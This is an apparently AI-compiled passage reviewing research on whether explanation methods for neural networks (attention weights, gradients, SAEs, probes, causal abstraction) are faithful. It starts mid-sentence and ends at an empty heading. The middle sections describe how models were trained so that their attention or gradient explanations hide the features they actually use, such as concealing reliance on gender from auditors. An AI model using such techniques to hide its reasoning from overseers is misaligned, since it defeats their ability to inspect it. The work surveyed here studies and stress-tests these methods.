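With L = 1, this formula gives 92% after five queries for detecting a 1% change in output from a 5% change in one feature. Testing ten features together is estimated to take roughly 20,000 queries, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The answer is reliable because someone has checked this model on this input, and such a check can exempt a claim about a targeted example from the theorem.

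### Attention patterns and balanced brackets

Feature attribution treats the model as a single function, but explanations that look inside the model also have problems. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) examine methods that look at one part of a network in isolation, such as an attention pattern or a weight matrix. Their test case is the Dyck languages, which consist of strings of balanced brackets, such as "[()]" but not "([)]".

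To close brackets correctly, a model has to track the most recent bracket that is still open. The textbook method uses a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when the matching bracket closes it. Earlier researchers found attention heads that concentrated on the last unclosed bracket. This pattern resembles reading the top of a stack, but it may not explain how transformers solve the task.

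Wen and colleagues analyse a two-layer transformer in which the first layer's output at each position depends only on the bracket's type and depth (how many brackets are open at that point). In the second layer, let s(k, q) be the attention score of an earlier bracket k when q is the last bracket so far, and let v_k be the vector that k contributes. Up to scaling, a matched pair adds

exp(s(open, q)) v_open + exp(s(close, q)) v_close

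to the output of the attention step. If the model predicts optimally on strings of every length, and every bracket contributes something, this sum must be zero. The gap s(open, q) − s(close, q) therefore can't depend on q. In terms of the weights,

(e_open − e_close)ᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q (e_q − e_q′) = 0 for all closing brackets q and q′

where e is the first layer's output for a bracket, and W_K and W_Q are the matrices that produce the attention scores. This is the *balance condition*. It is also sufficient, given suitable first-layer outputs and a large enough network after the attention step.

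The proof that balance is necessary resembles the pumping lemma from the theory of formal languages. Inserting a matched pair such as "()" into a string β times does not change the correct continuation. If each pair added a nonzero vector w, the attention output would be v + βw, where v comes from the rest of the string. The network rescales this to a fixed length, so as β grows the result approaches w/|w| and the information in v disappears, including which bracket is still open. A model that is optimal for strings of every length must therefore have w = 0.

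Balance restricts only the gap within each pair. Equal attention to every bracket satisfies it, and Wen and colleagues prove that a transformer with such attention can generate the language at any length. In the string "[()", for example, "[" might contribute a vector a, "(" a vector b, and ")" the opposite vector −b. The sum is a, which the later part of the network can use to determine that "[" is still open. Anyone who read the attention weights as importance scores would conclude that all three brackets mattered equally, although deleting "()" shouldn't change the prediction.

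An approximate version of the theorem covers nearly optimal models. If S is the size of what one matched pair adds, and P is the size of the attention output on a certain short string, then a nearly optimal model trained at length N must satisfy S ≤ (C/N)P for some constant C. A string of length N has room for about N/2 pairs, so what each pair adds must shrink as N grows. But "nearly optimal" is extremely strict here. With two types of bracket and an even chance of opening or closing, the permitted loss is below 16⁻ᴺ, and the theorem applies only when N is more than eight times the maximum depth. For a maximum depth of 4, the loss must be below 10⁻³⁹, which is far lower than training can reach.

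The experiments are therefore better evidence about real networks. Wen and colleagues trained small transformers on bracket strings, with 40 random starting points for each design. The networks reached at least 97% accuracy, and their attention patterns typically didn't look like a stack. On one string, the average squared difference between two networks' patterns was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated patterns. But the difference fell to 0.24 with the restricted first layer that the theorems assume. Training that design from different starting points kept producing similar patterns, even though the theorem allows many, and the patterns varied substantially only with a different learning rate or a different form of first-layer output. Balance was a better guide to performance than the patterns' appearance, and networks that violated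 the balance condition more did worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets.

Looking at a single weight matrix can also mislead. A large enough random transformer can very probably be pruned, by setting some of its weights to zero, to approximate any given smaller one. Wen and colleagues show that two networks pruned in this way can compute different functions and still contain identical copies of any chosen matrix. This can happen because the larger network has spare layers that only pass information along, and the matrix can be in one of those layers in both pruned networks.

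These results don't apply to an explanation that covers the whole mechanism of one particular network. In the equal-attention example, a researcher who examined the contributed vectors along with the attention weights would find the cancellation. Wen and colleagues therefore say that their findings don't contradict circuit studies of particular models.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

A whole mechanism is easiest to understand as an algorithm that the network carries out. *Causal abstraction* is a way of making that claim exact. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build their definition on the equation

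τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H the algorithm, i an intervention on the network and ω(i) the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. The function τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. Intervening on the network and then translating its state must give the same result as making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm.

Suppose the task is to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm computes B₁ (whether the first pair is equal) and B₂ (whether the second is), then outputs yes if B₁ = B₂. In a network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, two units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are the first pair. Both units are zero when x₁ = x₂ and they differ otherwise, so together they correspond to B₁. To test this, a researcher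 runs the network on an input with an equal first pair and an unequal second pair, for which the correct output is no, and replaces the two units' values with those from an input whose first pair is unequal. With the same change to B₁, the algorithm outputs yes, so the network should too if the units correspond to B₁. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

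Trained networks rarely keep a variable in units of its own. Researchers therefore apply an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, to a layer's activations, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and convert back with φ⁻¹. Most of them require φ to be linear, in effect a rotation, although the definition of causal abstraction does not. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, drop this requirement and prove that for any algorithm A, and any network N that meets five conditions, some φ makes the two agree on every swap:

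N_φ(x, I) = A(x, I) for every input x and every swap I

The conditions are that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer
- every answer is reachable from some activation in each layer
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables, with a neuron to spare in each layer
- the network already solves the task

The proof works because there are far more possible activations than texts. Texts are countable and real numbers are not, so φ can give every text its own value in every coordinate. Any one coordinate then identifies the input, and so determines the value of any variable in any algorithm. A swap that mixes coordinates from two texts usually produces a combination that belongs to no text, so φ⁻¹ can map it to any activation. Sutter and colleagues choose one for which the network gives the algorithm's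 answer, so φ is in effect an infinite lookup table that carries out the algorithm.

A computer couldn't store such a table, but trained maps came close on some tasks. When comparing pairs, a flexible map reached over 80% accuracy with an untrained network, compared with about 50% for guessing. Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. Flexible maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map was near-perfect throughout the model's training. These results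 go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. Comparisons with random weights are a useful check on other methods too.

Accuracy under linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own skill, which suggests that the maps were picking up something real. Sutter and colleagues agree that a linear restriction stops the result from being trivial. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task. They could also miss information that some networks appear to store non-linearly. Unrestricted maps can match almost anything, and nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity to allow. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a variable of this kind non-linearly, so the linear restriction may miss little in language models.

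Geiger and colleagues place the theorem in an older philosophical debate. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued that if any mapping counts, claims that a physical system implements a computation become trivial. Geiger and colleagues accept even unrestricted mappings as a minimal definition of implementation, but they deny that every implementation is an explanation. People usually want an explanation to help them predict what a system will do on new inputs. A child who can compare pairs of shapes and faces, and actually uses the algorithm with B₁ and B₂ to do it, should also be able to compare arrows pointing up and down. For that prediction to hold, the new objects have to feed into the same internal variables, so "not just any mapping will do". Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on altered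 versions of a task, such as prices in a different currency.

One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that were absent from the map's training data. But the flexible maps did well on unseen sentences of the same kind, even with untrained networks, so an ordinary held-out test would have missed the problem. Failure on new names is also not conclusive, since a map trained on many more names might handle new ones without the network having learned anything.

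The required maps are hard to learn for only some algorithms, although Geiger and colleagues describe them as strikingly difficult to learn. For an algorithm that copies the first object and does everything else in a single step, accuracy stayed near 50% under every map. A flexible map could fit 1,000 training examples of this algorithm with over 99% accuracy, but reached no more than 55% on the full training set of 1.28 million. Learning a map for the names task was easy.

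### From possible failures to failure rates

These proofs show that no guarantee can hold for every model in the classes they cover, but they don't imply that failures are common. Bilodeau and colleagues stress that uncountably many models can serve as their counter-examples, but an uncountable set can still have zero probability, as a line across a square does when a point in the square is picked at random. How often a trained model resembles a counter-example depends on what training tends to produce, and the proofs assume almost nothing about that.

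Limiting a claim to natural inputs would not avoid any of the three main results. The attribution theorem applies at any fixed input, however ordinary, because the model varies rather than the input. The equal-attention transformer works on normal bracket strings. A smaller set of inputs makes an arbitrary alignment map easier to construct, since the map has fewer cases to match. Limiting the claim to a particular trained model is more promising, if someone then tests the explanation by intervening on that model or querying it directly.

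The accompanying experiments measure failure only on tables and images, short bracket strings, and sentences built to a fixed pattern. They do not show how often explanations of a trained language model are wrong on ordinary text.

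## Experiments on models built to test an explanation method

Researchers have tested explanation methods on networks that they built or altered so as to know something about the right explanation in advance. Some altered a network so that its explanations changed but its predictions stayed almost the same. Others ran an explanation method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, or planted a cue in the training data that the network had to use to do well.

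### The dispute over attention weights

By 2019, papers on language processing often presented attention weights as explanations. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this practice, mostly on BiLSTMs, a type of recurrent network older than transformers. A BiLSTM reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each position. A single attention layer then gives each position a weight, and the prediction depends on the weighted average of the vectors.

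Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights of ordinary trained models with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and near 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, the correlation was 0.37 for gradients and about 0.30 for deletion. On telling hockey posts from baseball posts, it was at most 0.14 for either. When they replaced the models' BiLSTM with a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both tasks, so the BiLSTM's mixing of information across words is a likely cause of the disagreement. Jain and Wallace concede that neither gradients nor deletion can be taken as the true importance of a word, and that the many unimportant words in a long text may lower the correlation.

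Their better-known experiment changed the attention weights. For each text, they kept the vectors fixed and searched for weights as different as possible from the original ones that moved the output by no more than 0.01. The model gave one negative film review, which contains the phrase "what a waste of time", a 0.01 probability of being positive. The original weights emphasized "waste", but the output was still 0.01 with alternative weights that emphasized "was". Even shuffling the weights at random typically moved the output by only 0.006.

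The arithmetic of the last layer explains why such weights are easy to find. If h_t is the vector at position t, α_t its attention weight and θ the weights of the output layer, the score that the model converts into a probability is

θ · (Σ α_t h_t) = Σ α_t (θ · h_t)

The score that the model converts to a probability is a weighted average of one number per position. If the BiLSTM has spread the evidence that a review is negative to every position, each of those numbers might be around −4.6, and any weights would then give a probability of 0.01 that the review is positive. Even when the numbers vary, many different weightings give the same average, because a review of average length has 179 positions.

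The experiment does test whether the original model's answer depended on where its attention went, and often it did not. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital discharge notes. When the model judged that a patient had diabetes, moving the attention changed the output, probably because a few words in the notes indicate the diagnosis very reliably.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no model had produced Jain and Wallace's alternative attention weights. A trained attention layer computes its weights with the same parameters for every text, whereas Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternatives separately for each text. A fair comparison would use a second trained model that makes the same predictions with different attention weights across all the texts.

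Before building one, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the tasks needed attention at all, by fixing every weight to the same value. On two news-topic tasks, including the one about hockey and baseball, performance hardly changed. They dropped both, on the reasonable ground that weights a model can do without are no test of whether attention explains anything. On the remaining tasks they trained rivals to minimise

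TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

The first term is the distance between the rival's prediction ŷ_a and the original's ŷ_b. The second rewards the rival for having attention weights that differ from the original's, and λ sets how much this counts. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. The rivals in the table were trained with λ = 0.001.

| Task | Original model | Equal weights | Rival model | Simple model using original's weights | Simple model using rival's weights |
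|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in discharge notes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.690 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia in discharge notes | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.938 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Sentiment of single sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.815 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Sentiment of whole film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On every task except diabetes, the rival roughly matched the original with very different weights. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of weights was 0.58 to 0.62, where 0.69 means no overlap. On diabetes, a rival could keep the original's score of 0.775 only with a smaller divergence of 0.41. Jain and Wallace were therefore right that a model can make the same predictions with very different weights, but Wiegreffe and Pinter found that choosing weights separately for each text had considerably exaggerated how easily this happens.

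The last two columns come from a diagnostic test. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple classifier that sees each word without its context, and averaged its results using attention weights from one of the larger models. The classifier did well with the original models' weights. It did much worse with the rivals' weights on three tasks, and on both sentiment tasks it did worse with them than with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about the link between words and answers. But the test measures which words are useful for the task. Weights based on words marked by a human annotator might help the simple classifier just as much, without explaining anything about the BiLSTM.

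Two models may reach the same predictions in different ways, so the existence of a rival model does not show that the original's weights are unfaithful. To avoid this problem, researchers needed models whose reliance on particular words was certain.

### Hiding a known reason

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, built models to test attention as an explanation method. In one task, they labelled Wikipedia biographies as male or female purely by the pronouns in them. Models that saw the pronouns reached 100% accuracy, while models trained with the pronouns hidden reached 73% at best. Any model near 100% must therefore be using the pronouns.

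They then trained models with an added penalty for paying attention to a forbidden set of words I:

R = −λ log(1 − Σ_{i∈I} α_i)

The penalty is zero when the forbidden words get no attention and 0.69λ when they get half of it, and it grows without limit as their share approaches 100%. In the BiLSTM, the pronouns' share of the attention fell from 96.8% to less than 0.000001%, and accuracy stayed at 100%. In BERT, an early transformer from Google, their average share fell from 80.8% to less than 0.001%, and accuracy was 99.9%.

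Pruthi and colleagues also worked out how the models stayed accurate with so little attention on the pronouns. When they set that attention to exactly zero in the altered BiLSTM, it still classified over 99% of biographies correctly, so the information had moved to neighbouring positions before the attention layer. A simpler model that could not move information between positions fell to about 50% under the same treatment. It had still been using the pronouns, making up for their tiny attention weights with much longer vectors. For example, a weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 100 contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 2.

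Deception did not work for every model in another task, which was to judge the sentiment of a film review with an unrelated Wikipedia sentence attached. The forbidden words were those of the review. The BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61% once its attention shifted away from the review, while BERT's stayed close to 90.8%. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the smaller models lacked the capacity to classify accurately while keeping their attention off the forbidden words. If so, larger models may be easier to manipulate in this way.

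They also showed three graduate students biographies with words highlighted according to a BiLSTM's attention weights, along with the model's prediction of whether each person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. The training data linked gender strongly to occupation. With the original attention weights, the students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the altered weights, they judged that it had influenced none, yet they still rated the highlights 2.67 out of 4 for capturing the model's reasons, against 3.00 for the originals. Three people is a very small sample, but they agreed almost perfectly. The 66% is also only the students' judgement, and it may be too high. Models trained without the gender words still got 93.3% right, compared with 96.4% with them, so gender may have made little difference to many of the predictions the students thought it had influenced.

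### Steep gradients with little effect

Gradients seem harder to falsify than attention, because they depend on all of a model's parameters. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, showed that someone who controls the model can falsify them anyway. A function of one number illustrates the trick:

f(x) = x + 0.001 sin(10,000x)

A small, rapid ripple can change a function's gradient greatly while barely changing its output. For example, adding a ripple to the function x can change the output by no more than 0.001 yet make the slope, which was always 1, vary between −9 and 11.

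Wang and colleagues trained a small "facade" network with very large gradients at words they chose. The network gives every possible answer about the same probability, so it has little influence on the result when its output is added to that of an ordinary BERT classifier. They interleaved the weights of the two networks so that the combination could run as a single larger BERT. The combined model made the same prediction as the original on 99% of sentiment examples and 98% of examples about how two sentences relate. The table shows how often the first word of the text got the highest score before and after adding a facade that targeted it.

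| Task | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8.3% → 99.5% | 7.9% → 98.3% | 2.2% → 2.8% |
| Relation between two sentences | 0.6% → 98.3% | 1.1% → 97.1% | 0.3% → 2.5% |
| Question answering | 0.5% → 49.0% | 0.4% → 62.7% | 5.6% → 5.6% |
| Surgeon or other physician | 5.8% → 97.4% | 6.4% → 87.9% | 1.0% → 2.9% |

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the input, didn't help. Integrated Gradients was far more resistant because its scores add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline. For f with a baseline of 0, the score is x + 0.001 sin(10,000x), which is almost exactly x despite the ripple. But when Wang and colleagues also trained the original BERT to have small gradients, Integrated Gradients ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of sentiment examples, though in only 5.6% of the sentence pairs.

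The gradient in this experiment is, strictly speaking, correct, because the combined model is very sensitive to tiny changes in the numbers that represent the first word. But that sensitivity doesn't show that the word is important, since nobody can change a word by a tiny amount. The experiment therefore refutes the claim that the gradient identifies the words behind the answer, but not the narrower claim that it describes how the model responds to tiny changes.

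Wang and colleagues point out that this trick would not affect methods that only query the model's outputs, such as LIME and SHAP. Other researchers have fooled those methods in other ways. As of 2020, nobody had shown that one model could fool every kind of method at once, so Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods that differ as much as possible.

### What deliberate deception shows about ordinary models

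The attention and gradient experiments both added a term, absent from ordinary training, that rewarded misleading explanations. For comparison, Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained second models with λ = 0, which had to match the original's predictions but were not rewarded for different attention. The difference in weights was then only 0.04 to 0.10, compared with 0.58 or more for the rivals in the table. It seems that models that make the same predictions do not usually differ much in their attention unless they are trained to. However, starting training from different random numbers can make a larger difference, and did so for patients without diabetes.

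An auditor needs to worry about deliberate manipulation, because a lender who wants to hide its use of a protected characteristic has a motive to alter the model and full access to it. Wang and colleagues used their facade for a very similar kind of concealment. Gender pronouns in the occupation task scored 15% above the average word under the gradient method before the change and 56% below it afterwards. For an auditor in this position, a single demonstration is enough to rule out relying on plain gradients or attention weights alone, however rarely they fail by accident.

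The demonstrations are much weaker evidence about models that nobody has tampered with. Wang and colleagues describe theirs as a worst-case stress test. Jain and Wallace's low correlations received less attention than their altered weights, but the correlations are more relevant here because they come from ordinary models.

### Running a method on an untrained network

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so an explanation of it can't describe anything learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to test methods that highlight the important parts of an image. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the highlights at each stage with the originals. In a separate test, they trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels,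 with over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones.

Plain gradients changed substantially under both checks, as a method that depends on the model should. Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced almost the same highlights no matter how many layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output to that of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines in a picture without using any model. The outlines often coincide with the object in the photograph, so they look like a sensible explanation.

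With random weights, Integrated Gradients still produced pictures that looked much like the original ones, but the positive and negative scores were scrambled, and the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero. The pictures looked alike because the formula multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. If the input image is a white digit on a black background and the baseline is black, every background pixel scores zero whatever the weights are, so the digit's shape shows in the highlights of any network.

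*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that, on images, methods that left the gradients unmodified responded to random weights. But whether Guided Backprop passes the check depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the check with pictures that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided Backprop passed because it highlighted the right object in the trained models and gave visibly different results for a model with random weights. When a picture contains only one object, a good method and an edge detector may both highlight it, in which case the check can't distinguish them.

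Passing the check is also weak evidence, and cannot establish that a method's explanations are faithful. A program that returned new random scores every time would pass easily, because its output would change whenever the weights did. The check can still rule out a method for a given purpose.

### Sparse autoencoders and random weights

The same control has caused trouble for a more recent method. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to copy a language model's activations through a bottleneck of an unusual kind. For an activation vector a, the type most used in these tests computes

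z = TopK(W a + b),  â = V z + c

and learns W, V, b and c so that â is as close to a as possible. The vector z is much longer than a, but TopK sets all except its k largest entries to zero. With an expansion factor of 64 and k = 32, an activation of 4,096 numbers becomes a list of 262,144 "latents", of which at most 32 are active at once. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept, such as a programming language or a tone of voice.

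People can't examine so many latents by hand, so researchers automate the work. A language model is given passages where a latent is active and writes a description of what they share. It then gets other passages with certain words marked and uses the description to judge whether the latent was active on those words. On this test, a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers have often treated a high score as evidence that the autoencoder found something meaningful.

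Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several versions of those models with random weights. They then scored the interpretability of 100 latents from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores differed more in the smaller models, and earlier work with one-layer transformers had found a clear difference.

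Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which every word got a new random vector each time it appeared. Scores were near chance, so the scoring procedure doesn't simply give high scores to everything. The random networks must preserve something that this control destroys, most likely the identity of the words. In an untrained network, the word "great" still enters as the same vector every time, and random layers don't erase it. A latent that is active only on "great" is easy to describe accurately.

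So the descriptions of the random network may well be faithful, as Heap and colleagues themselves suggest. The error is to infer from a high score that the latent represents something the model learned. They found a measure that did separate the two cases. If p_t is the share of a latent's activity that falls on word t, its entropy is

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

A latent active on a single word has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight words has an entropy of 3 (using log base 2). In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if latents there respond to more abstract properties of the text. In the random models, it tended to be lower and didn't rise this way. Entropy is only a rough guide to abstractness, since a latent that responds to eight unrelated words also has an entropy of 3, but it measures something the description score doesn't.

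### From a failed control to a usable test

Networks with random weights can provide a baseline for an explanation method as well as expose its flaws. Researchers can run the method on many such networks to learn what results to expect when there is nothing learned to find, then check whether a trained network's results exceed that baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does this for probes.

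In an experiment with an untrained BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews, a simple probe on the network's activations predicted the reviews' sentiment better than chance. The network's random layers keep some trace of which words were in each sentence, and the probe learns from the correct labels which traces go with positive reviews.

To turn the example into a test, the paper draws B networks with random weights and trains the same probe on each. If T is the accuracy on the trained network, the p-value is

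p = (1 + number of random networks with accuracy at least T) / (B + 1)

Suppose the probe is 80% accurate on the trained network and at least that accurate on 7 of 100 random ones. Then p = 8/101, or about 0.08, which isn't strong evidence that training contributed anything. With 20 random networks the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05, so even a test that small can be informative.

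With 100 random networks and 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. The probes' accuracy would therefore be poor evidence that BERT represents sentiment. This doesn't prove that BERT represents no sentiment, and its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random networks.

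Another experiment tested whether the latitude and longitude of places could be predicted from the 160-million-parameter Pythia's activations for their names. This time the paper kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them, to measure what those layers add. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers did slightly better than the word vectors alone and clearly better than the random layers. Comparing the trained layers only with guessing would have made them seem to be the source of information that was mostly already in the word vectors.

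Each of these tests covers one model, one task and one kind of control, so they are well suited to limited claims. The same method can pass on a geography task in Pythia and fail on a sentiment task in BERT. For probes, the tests can show that training made some information easier to recover, but not that the model uses it. For word scores, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests a more demanding statistic, the correlation between the scores and the measured effects of changing the input, which would test faithfulness more directly.

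### Planting the right answer

Random networks show what an explanation should not contain, but to learn what it should contain, researchers can arrange the training data so that a model has only one way to succeed. Adding a cue that goes with the label isn't enough, because the model may rely on something else. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022) identifies this problem in an earlier benchmark that put dogs and birds on different backgrounds. The benchmark's designers had assumed that the correct explanation was the background alone, but a model could achieve high accuracy from the animals alone.

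To ensure that a model uses a planted cue, Zhou and colleagues first weaken the link between the original data and the labels. They keep each example's label with probability r and otherwise switch it to the only other label, then add a cue that matches the new label. When r = 0.5, the original content doesn't help predict the label, so a model without the cue can only guess. A model that scores 95% on 200 test images must be using the cue, since the chance of guessing that well is less than one in 10⁴³.

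They tried this on photographs of similar bird species, with cues such as a watermark, a blur or a shift in colour added to one class. Seventy of their 100 models exceeded 95% accuracy. A correct explanation would place nearly all the importance in the region the cue can occupy, even for a picture without the cue, because the model may be responding to its absence. None of the five methods tested did this consistently. SHAP did best, but when the region covered 40% of the picture, it placed an average of only 69% of the importance there, compared with 40% for random highlights. The methods were often better at detecting the presence of a watermark than its absence.

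When r is above 0.5 the original content becomes useful too, and there is no single correct division of the credit. Shapley values, which SHAP approximates, still set a minimum for the cue. Let p be the model's accuracy with the cue, with or without the original content, and let a be its accuracy from the original content alone, which can be at most r. Guessing gives 0.5. The cue's share of the credit is then

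(2p − 0.5 − a) / (2p − 1) ≥ (2p − 0.5 − r) / (2p − 1)

For a nearly perfect model this minimum is 1.5 − r, so if 80% of the labels remain unchanged (r = 0.8), the cue should get at least 70% of the credit. SHAP's scores for watermarks fell as r rose, as expected, but its scores for other cues did not show this trend. The comparison is a little unfair to SHAP because it divides up the model's output on one picture, not its accuracy over many.

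For text, Zhou and colleagues gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. They trained a BiLSTM with attention, closely following Wiegreffe and Pinter's design. It classified over 97% of reviews correctly, which it could do only by using the articles. Over 11 training runs, the articles received an average of 10.3% of the attention, compared with their 7.9% share of the words. Anyone looking at the attention highlights would have missed that the model relied on the articles.

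Pruthi and colleagues also trained models in the ordinary way, before adding any penalty, and these models provide a second test of whether attention can find a planted cue. The first test alone does not show that it cannot.

| Task | Informative words, and their share of the text | Model | Accuracy | Attention on informative words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in biographies | Pronouns, 7.6% | Separate word vectors | 100% | 99.2% |
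| Gender in biographies | Pronouns, 7.6% | BiLSTM | 100% | 96.8% |
| Gender in biographies | Pronouns, 7.6% | BERT, average of heads | 100% | 80.8% |
| Film review plus unrelated sentence | The review, 45.5% | Separate word vectors | 70.7% | 48.4% |
| Film review plus unrelated sentence | The review, 45.5% | BiLSTM | 76.9% | 77.7% |
| Film review plus unrelated sentence | The review, 45.5% | BERT, average of heads | 90.8% | 59.0% |
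| Beer reviews with planted articles | Articles, 7.9% | BiLSTM | over 97% | 10.3% |

Attention was an excellent guide to the words that mattered in the biographies, but it was hardly better than chance in the beer reviews, even though the network was similar and the cue just as decisive. Among the film-review models, the one that used separate word vectors gave the review a share of attention barely larger than its share of the words, while the BiLSTM gave it a far larger share. Pruthi and colleagues also trained recurrent networks to copy or reverse a sequence, and 94% to 99% of the networks' attention fell on the correct input word. These results support claims about faithfulness that specify a task and a model, as Jacovi and Goldberg proposed, rather than a general claim that attention is faithful or unfaithful.

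An evaluator may need to test the particular trained model whose explanations people will use. In a harder version of the beer task, only the articles in one half of the review matched the label, while those in the other half were uninformative. When the informative half came first, its articles received 15.9% of the attention on average over 11 runs, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. In one run, the model's attention went only to the informative articles, but this pattern didn't recur reliably. All of these models had the same design and task, and all were over 97% accurate, so a test on one of them would have been a poor guide to the next.

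Rationale models did better at the simpler beer task. In these models, a selector picks out some of the words and a classifier sees only those words, so it can't rely on anything else. Zhou and colleagues trained them to select between 7% and 15% of the words, and all but one picked out nearly as many of the articles as that limit allowed. But in the harder task they often included uninformative articles along with the informative ones, especially when the researchers had trained the selector by reinforcement learning. The selected words were enough to produce the answer, but a reader couldn't tell which of them had contributed to it.

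Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run before anyone relies on a method. Developers would plant a known cue in their own data, train a model that has to use it, and check whether the method finds it. This takes little work for a small classifier and gives much more relevant evidence than a published result on another task. But a successful dry run only shows that the method can find a cue someone chose, in a different model from the one in use. In the bird experiments, SHAP gave more importance to watermarks with larger lettering, even though the models used the watermarks at every size. Developers probably most need to find the inconspicuous accidental cues, since they would already have noticed the others.

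## Tests that delete or change words in the input

When researchers plant a cue, they know what a faithful explanation should identify, but this works only for models they train for the purpose. To test explanations of a model already in use, they usually delete words from the input and measure how much the prediction changes. Comprehensiveness measures the change when the highest-scoring words are deleted, and sufficiency measures it when all the others are. Even a claim limited to natural inputs is therefore tested by how the model responds to text with words missing.

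### How models respond to damaged text

If a model's prediction changes when a film review loses most of its words, the model may have lost evidence, or it may be responding to the strangeness of the text. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, showed that the second effect can be large. They trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on classification tasks in the ordinary way, then replaced every word of the test texts with a mask, the placeholder such models use for a hidden word. With only the length of each text left to go on, the models did worse than if they had always given the most common answer. When accuracy falls after someone masks the top-scoring words, the masks themselves could therefore be partly responsible.

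Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the usual objection to off-distribution text needs a stronger argument. They say there is no doubt that a single trained model's confidence fell because someone removed words, and they argue that asking what it would have done if it had been trained on such text is asking about a different model. They object instead that the scores mislead people. Readers expect word scores to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on unfamiliar text the output depends heavily on chance factors such as the random numbers that training started from.

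Their example is a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the only word always leaves the same input, a lone mask, which never appeared in the training data. Suppose two training runs both give "great" a 0.9 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask 0.3 and the other gives it 0.8. "Great" then scores 0.6 in the first model and 0.1 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word. The scores are correct about what happens when a mask replaces "great", and the gradients in Wang and colleagues' facade experiment were correct about tiny changes, but neither the scores nor the gradients are a good guide to what the model learned.

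Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words: deleting them, replacing them with a mask or a vector of zeros, averaging the predictions over plausible replacement words, and stopping the model from attending to them. Some produced inputs more familiar to the model than others did, but changing how the model was trained helped much more than any of them.

### Measures that contradict one another

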